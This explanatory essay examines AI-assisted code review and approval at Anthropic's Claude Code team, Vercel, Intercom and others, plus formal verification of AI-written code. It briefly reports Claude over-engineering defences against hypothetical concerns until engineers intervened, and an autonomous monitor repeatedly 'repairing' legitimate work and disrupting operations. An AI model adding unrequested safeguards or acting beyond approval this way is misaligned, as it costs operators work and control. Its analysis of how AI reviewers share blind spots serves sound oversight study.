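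AI reviewers can raise coverage too. Osmani reports that after Anthropic introduced its own AI reviewer, the share of its pull requests getting a review the company considered substantive rose from 16% to 54%. The increase doesn't show that people were reading more of the code.

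## Teams that have cut back human reading of code

Some teams no longer expect a person to read every change. The most detailed account is *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), by Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team has handed most of the reading to machines.

They argue that human attention is scarce and should go where a mistake would do the most damage. They want most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. They include the condition about reverts and incidents because saving time on reading doesn't help if people then spend that time repairing what bad code broke.

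### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

If an engineer asks Claude to reword a confusing error message, for example, Claude runs the tests, the build and the style checks before anyone opens a pull request. A second agent then reviews the diff without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. Most changes go through at least one round of AI review and repair before the team asks a person to look.

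Once the pull request is open, the required automated checks run, and any failure blocks the merge. In one AI review, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the review lists the confirmed ones by severity. A separate AI review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge. Anthropic sells a version that comments on pull requests but neither approves nor blocks them.

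Next, a classifier estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. The error message change might need no approval. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, and some parts of the code always need a person's approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks among these parts. The refund feature from the earlier example would therefore still go to a human reviewer.

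A merge queue then reruns the checks on the latest version of the code with the change added, which can expose two changes that work separately but not together. New code goes out behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn it on for some users and off again. Anthropic's employees use it first, then people who take the newest release, then those on the stable release. The change's author and the on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

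According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for the AI reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if its score goes up. The team limited reviews to three rounds after one pull request went through more than 50 overnight. After the third round, the reviewer prompts the author to rethink the change.

### What the team's figures show

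Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's repository more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have gone up. For example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 20, then exactly twice as many merges and a 40% lower share would mean 2,000 merges and 24 reverts in September.

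The share can also fall while faults stay just as common, because it excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet or that the team fixed without a revert. When the figures came out on October 15, people had at least three and a half months to find faults in June's changes, but as little as two weeks for September's. If agents split the same work into twice as many pull requests, the same faults also make up a smaller share.

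The models changed over the same months. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) marks four public release dates between June 9 and September 1, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so reverts could become rarer even if review caught a smaller share of them. Because the team compares its results only with its own earlier ones, nobody can separate the effect of the process from that of the models. Anthropic also sells both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it. Still, the figures are evidence against the prediction that a team that stops reading most of its code will soon revert a growing share of it.

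Osmani, Lunt and Wang also cite the growth of Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's. Anthropic (2026) gives an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks more like the busiest day than a typical one, because the chart Willison reproduces has about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 a day is far more than people could read, since at five minutes per change it would take about 177 people eight hours every day.

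*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a retrospective analysis at Anthropic found automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past production incidents. Those bugs had already got past whatever checks they went through, so they were probably harder to spot than most, and catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But the AI reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, at least in the version available by June 2026.

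### Letting low-risk changes skip review

Vercel, a web hosting company with its own AI review agent, has published figures that include a comparison group. Its largest repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve every one. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, pull requests waited an average of 29 hours to merge under that rule, yet people approved over half of them without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Customers quoted in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also said that many pull requests got a skim rather than a deep read. If review is that shallow, teams lose less by skipping it than it seems.

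Vercel had an AI model label each change as high or low risk, quoting the relevant lines before it gave a label. High-risk changes are those that affect logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, or that touch 100 or more files. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests and switched-off features. At first the labels had no effect, and engineers could report mistakes. Then Vercel let low-risk changes merge on its agent's approval alone.

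| Low-risk changes at Vercel | Merged | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 671 | 0 |
| Reviewed by a person | 513 | 2 |

Vercel found that skipping review made no measurable difference, but there were so few reverts that only a large difference would have been measurable. The true revert rate for the unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%.

The two groups also weren't alike. Authors could still ask for a review, and 43% of low-risk changes got one voluntarily, which matches the 513 out of 1,184 in the table. Engineers probably asked for help with the changes that worried them most, so the reviewed group may have been riskier from the start. (The 58% in Vercel's title refers to all pull requests. In these figures only 57% of the low-risk ones skipped review, so the title probably describes a later period.)

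Vercel also hoped that people would review better if they had fewer reviews to do, but the results are mixed. The average reviewer went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but the share that people rubber-stamped hardly changed, going from 12.4% to 11.9%. In the only rollback that involved an incident, the classifier had marked the change as high risk and a person had approved it anyway. This is a single case, but it shows that a human reviewer can miss the fault in a change already marked as risky.

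The method also depends on how well the classifier identifies risky changes. In the hypothetical example of a developer who reads only the riskiest 400 lines, the advantage disappeared if the developer didn't know where the mistakes were. Vercel's classifier marks 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, so roughly one in 13 of these can merge without a person reading them. Some of the missed changes may be harmless, but they could also include those that most needed review.

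Two other companies report similar results. At Intercom, which makes customer service software, AI approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The agent does not approve large changes, which pushes engineers to split them into smaller ones that are easier to check and undo. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code and 5.39% of human-written ones.

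That comparison is less impressive than it looks. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult. The comparison also combines AI-written code approved by people with AI-written code approved by AI systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI approval.

*How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, by Bates, reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at the marketing software company Customer.io. The true incident rate could still be almost 0.8%, by the same calculation that gives 0.6% for Vercel. At that rate, a team merging 400 such changes a week could expect about three incidents a week.

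### An operator who couldn't read the code

These companies employ engineers who could read the code, but Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose operator could not have built it alone. They interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

She left the programming and much of the technical review to agents, but made the decisions with lasting effects herself. Agents could propose code and propose lessons for later sessions, but only she could release a change to the live system or make a lesson permanent. The system's design and file permissions prevented the agents from accessing live data. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers.

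She could confirm that a feature worked, such as a scheduling page, by trying it herself in the private test version. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished, so she relied on other software to check, and some of it gave misleading results. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without triggering an alarm.

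Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. With this method, if 10 of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, the pass rate would be 100%.

In the most serious incident, a monitor that could act without human approval misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. Ferris and Bonilla don't say how much damage the disruption caused or whether an expert who read the code would have foreseen it, so the incident isn't clear evidence that leaving code unread caused harm. A limit on automatic repairs would probably have contained the damage even if nobody had read the code.

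The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had the project's tests checked by recreating the failure each one was supposed to detect and confirming that the test then failed. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security concerns that hadn't been used to design the checks, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). Covering a concern doesn't prove that the platform is secure, and the study didn't compare the project with one whose developers read the code.

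### AI reviewers that miss the same bugs

On the healthcare platform, the agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it. Nearly half of the respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisations rely on agents to review their own code. paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is also Claude.

Extra reviewers help much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents look for bugs and each misses 30% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about one bug in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If they all miss the same bugs, the five together still miss 30%. Agents that vote on findings can also reject a real bug because they all misread the code in the same way.

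paddo looked for such blind spots in five weeks of personal logs. In 51 cases, a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude had. It found at least one serious bug in 29 of them, including a refund counted twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe.

The logs are rough evidence because one large pull request produced 12 of the 29 cases, Claude judged which findings were real, and some code changed between the two reviews. They also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. A separate test comes closer to showing a blind spot. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

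As a remedy, paddo suggests adding a reviewer model from another company, which costs little. It can't catch everything, because on one change no company's model passed the tests. Several models may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, so someone or something has to sort them. Anthropic's engineers had a related problem with reviewers that search for flaws. Willison quotes them as saying that this kind of review "can also be myopic", and that skilled engineers had to stop Claude from building defences against hypothetical concerns.

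### Who understands the code and who answers for it

Code review also spreads knowledge, as Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft. When an AI reviews the code, the team learns nothing from the review unless people read its comments. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

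Probably nobody has ever understood all the code in a large project. Vercel argues that people can agree on the design before the work starts and let machines verify the result. That preserves a general understanding of the system, but an engineer repairing a fault at night also needs to know what particular pieces of code are for. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who built a game with an agent had trouble explaining this about their own code.

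Quick rollback makes the loss of understanding less serious, because an engineer can switch off a broken feature without knowing why it broke. But rollback can't recover money that the refund feature has already paid to the wrong customers. The Claude Code team measures human time by approvals, comments and waiting, and watches reverts and incidents as a safeguard. A gradual loss of understanding wouldn't affect any of these measures until something broke and people were slow to fix it.

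These teams also hold developers responsible for code that nobody has read. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it. At Intercom, engineers must watch their changes go live and be ready to roll them back, no matter who approved them. *Human standards*, from the maker of Kiro, another coding tool, says developers are responsible for code that ships under their names, but also that reading every line doesn't scale.

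These rules make clear who has to respond when something goes wrong, but they don't give that person grounds for saying beforehand that the code is right. They could also leave one engineer to take the blame for a judgement that a classifier and several AI reviewers made. They are more reasonable where the author has checked the result in some other way and can undo any damage.

External auditors may accept AI approval. Vercel argues that its compliance rules require an organised process for authorising, testing and documenting changes, but don't specifically require a colleague to read them. It adds that 52% of approvals under the old system had no documentation, whereas the classifier always records its reasons. Intercom consulted its auditors before it expanded AI approval. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* is more cautious and tells customers to require approval from a code owner,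 the person or team responsible for that part of the code.

### Proving code correct instead of reading it

Machine-checked proof could replace more of the reading than AI review can. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, while a test tries only particular inputs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof the system produces.

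Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried formal verification on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code, the version a processor runs, and in doing so found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

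*Pre-QED* (2026) explains the method. Each library already had a fuzz test, a small program that feeds the library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers compile the library and its fuzz test into one program and combine it with a mathematical description of the processor and operating system. From these, software generates a precise statement that, in essence, the fuzz test always passes. No one writes any part of this statement by hand. Claude then constructs a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it.

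The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Even 180 million lines would take one person about 450 working years to read at 18 seconds a line, but nobody has to read the proofs because the checker verifies them.

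People still have to decide whether the property Claude proved is the one they want. A billing program that never crashes can still pay every customer the wrong refund. Proofs about crashes can also be too narrow. *Pre-QED* shows that a proof built from a fuzz test covers only one way of using the library, so it can hold while the library still has bugs. For instance, if the fuzz test always opens a file, reads it and then closes it, the proof would remain valid even if a program could crash by reading the file after closing it. To address this, *Pre-QED* offers new test programs for 29 libraries that model every permitted way of using them.

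Another gap appears when the proof is about a model of the code instead of the code itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude translate part of Anthropic's software into a formal language, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that such a proof holds only for the model and the specification, the statement of what the code should do. It doesn't cover anything the translation leaves out. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, though their point doesn't depend on trusting them. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this gap by working on the compiled program, but they still had to rely on their description of the processor and operating system.

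For the refund feature, a developer could ask for a proof that the refund always equals the monthly price times the unused days, divided by the days in that month. The developer would then have one line to read instead of 300. But if an agent writes the specification and uses 30 instead of the number of days in the month, the proof can succeed even though the code refunds the wrong amount. Liu and Wei (2026), in *KVerus*, used AI to help prove 23 functions in an operating system project, and people had to repair some incorrect specifications.

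Short specifications can be hard to check too. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were short specifications of this kind, and participants missed about half of the wrong ones. Developers may do better with a rule about their own product, especially if they also work out a few answers by hand, as with the $32 refund in March.
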